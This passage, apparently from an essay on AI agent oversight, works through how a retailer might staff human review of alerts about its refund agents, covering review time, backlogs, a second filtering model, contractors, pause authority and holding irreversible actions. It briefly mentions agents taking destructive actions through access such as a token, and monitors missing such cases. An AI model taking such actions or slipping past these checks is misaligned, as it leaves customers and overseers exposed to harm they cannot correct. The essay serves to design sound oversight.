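Going from 0.1% to 0.5% takes 19 more reviewers and lets them see eight more harmful runs a day. Going from 0.5% to 2% takes another 70 reviewers and adds only one more harmful run a day. Those 70 reviewers might be worth hiring if a single harmful run could wipe out the company's data, but if the harm is a stolen €80 refund, the retailer would do better to spend the money on a better filter.

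Cutting review time from six minutes to two saves 16 posts, so a manager who has to save money will look at the minutes column first. The list will still contain the same number of real cases, but reviewers will recognise fewer of them. At an ordinary reading speed, a reviewer can read about 1,400 words in six minutes and fewer than 500 in two. The 7,230 words that the five agents exchanged over a trivia question would have taken a careful reader half an hour. If reviewers with two minutes per alert recognise only half of the real cases, the retailer stops nine harmful runs a day and lets 11 through, while its records show that a person has reviewed every alert.

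Even six minutes doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch a problem. If reviewers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, they would stop two or three of the 18 in 100 hours of work. They should do much better, because reviewing is their whole job, while the testers were also trying to finish a program. Nobody seems to have measured how much better. The retailer could find out by planting known cases in the queue, as the insurer does with its handlers.

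Staffing also has to allow for days when more alerts arrive than usual. Seventeen reviewers can handle 1,020 alerts a day, only 20 more than usually arrive. If the number of alerts doubles for one day, 980 will be left over, and the team will need seven weeks to clear them at 20 a day. A backlog that long can lead reviewers to skim. With 20 reviewers, the team would clear the backlog in four days.

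Adding a second automatic stage may be the cheapest way to reduce the reviewers' workload. If another model read the 1,000 alerts and discarded 80% of the false ones and 10% of the real ones, about 213 would remain, 16 of them real. Five people could cover those all week, so the retailer would save 19 posts but miss about two more harmful runs a day. It should still have somebody read a random sample of the discarded alerts, because Anthropic's second stage discarded the alerts about accidentally deleted computing jobs.

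### Full-time or part-time, and expert in what

The retailer could hire 24 full-time reviewers or ask 48 customer service staff to spend half their time on reviewing. Full-time reviewers learn how the agent usually behaves, and nobody calls them away to answer the phone. But their work would be as repetitive as the tutors' and there would be far more of it, and they would slowly lose touch with the job the agent does. Part-time reviewers keep their skill in that job, but they cost more to train, and they tend to put their main job ahead of reviewing, as the tutors did. Fixed hours would help, such as two hours of alerts each morning with the phone off. A small full-time group could then cover nights and weekends.

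People who know refunds are probably a better choice for reading alerts than people who know software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports this indirectly. The company used a model to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People in software jobs achieved a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, in about 30% of sessions, against 26% for everyone else. Knowledge of the task made a bigger difference. Novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, and people with at least intermediate knowledge in 28% to 33%. When something went wrong during a session, novices succeeded in 4% of cases and experts in 15%.

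These people were directing an agent, not checking one for harm. One model also rated both expertise and success from the same records, so people may have looked more expert because their sessions went well. Still, most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a retailer might not need its most experienced staff to review alerts, only people who know the work reasonably well.

PocketOS needed a technical expert, because a car rental expert could have reviewed the agent's work all year without noticing the token. The retailer therefore also needs an engineer or two who know what the agents can access, check their permissions after each change, and try to make a copy of the agent do something destructive. This work doesn't grow with the number of runs, so even a small company can afford some of it, perhaps by hiring someone for a few days each quarter. American hospitals seem to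 favor subject experts. They name committees and department heads as accountable more often than IT staff, which is fine for judging a sepsis score but doesn't settle who checks the system's connections.

### Contractors, and who may press stop

Many companies will be tempted to outsource the reviewing as well. A contractor can staff night shifts and add 20 people after a product launch, and Waymo already uses outside vendors for about half of the agents who advise its cars. There is little evidence on whether contractors catch fewer faults than employees. Anthropic's 1,053 testers came through a vendor and had no stake in the systems they were protecting, so their poor result may apply more to contractors than to employees.

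The terms of the contract probably matter more than who employs the reviewers. A vendor that earns a fee per alert makes more money if its staff read faster. The retailer could instead pay by the hour and add a bonus for finding planted cases. Hiring a vendor would also mean letting outsiders read customers' messages and having someone at the company answer their questions about what counts as a reasonable refund. It seems workable to have contractors do the first reading and employees handle the doubtful cases, provided that the contractors can reach an employee at any hour.

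Reviewers also need the authority to stop what the agents are doing. At 200,000 runs a day, about 4,200 finish every half hour. If a bad update makes the agents refund everyone who asks, and a reviewer notices at once but spends 30 minutes looking for a manager, thousands of conversations will finish before anyone can step in. The reviewer should be able to pause all refunds herself while the agents keep answering questions. The company can limit needless pauses by having a manager review each one within the hour.

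Even the quickest reviewer will be too late to stop an action that nobody can undo, so the retailer has to make the agent wait before taking it. If the agent holds every deletion for 24 hours and every refund above €200 for one hour, reviewers have time to stop them. Database deletions are rarely urgent, and customers will accept an hour's wait for a refund more easily than the retailer's sales department expects.
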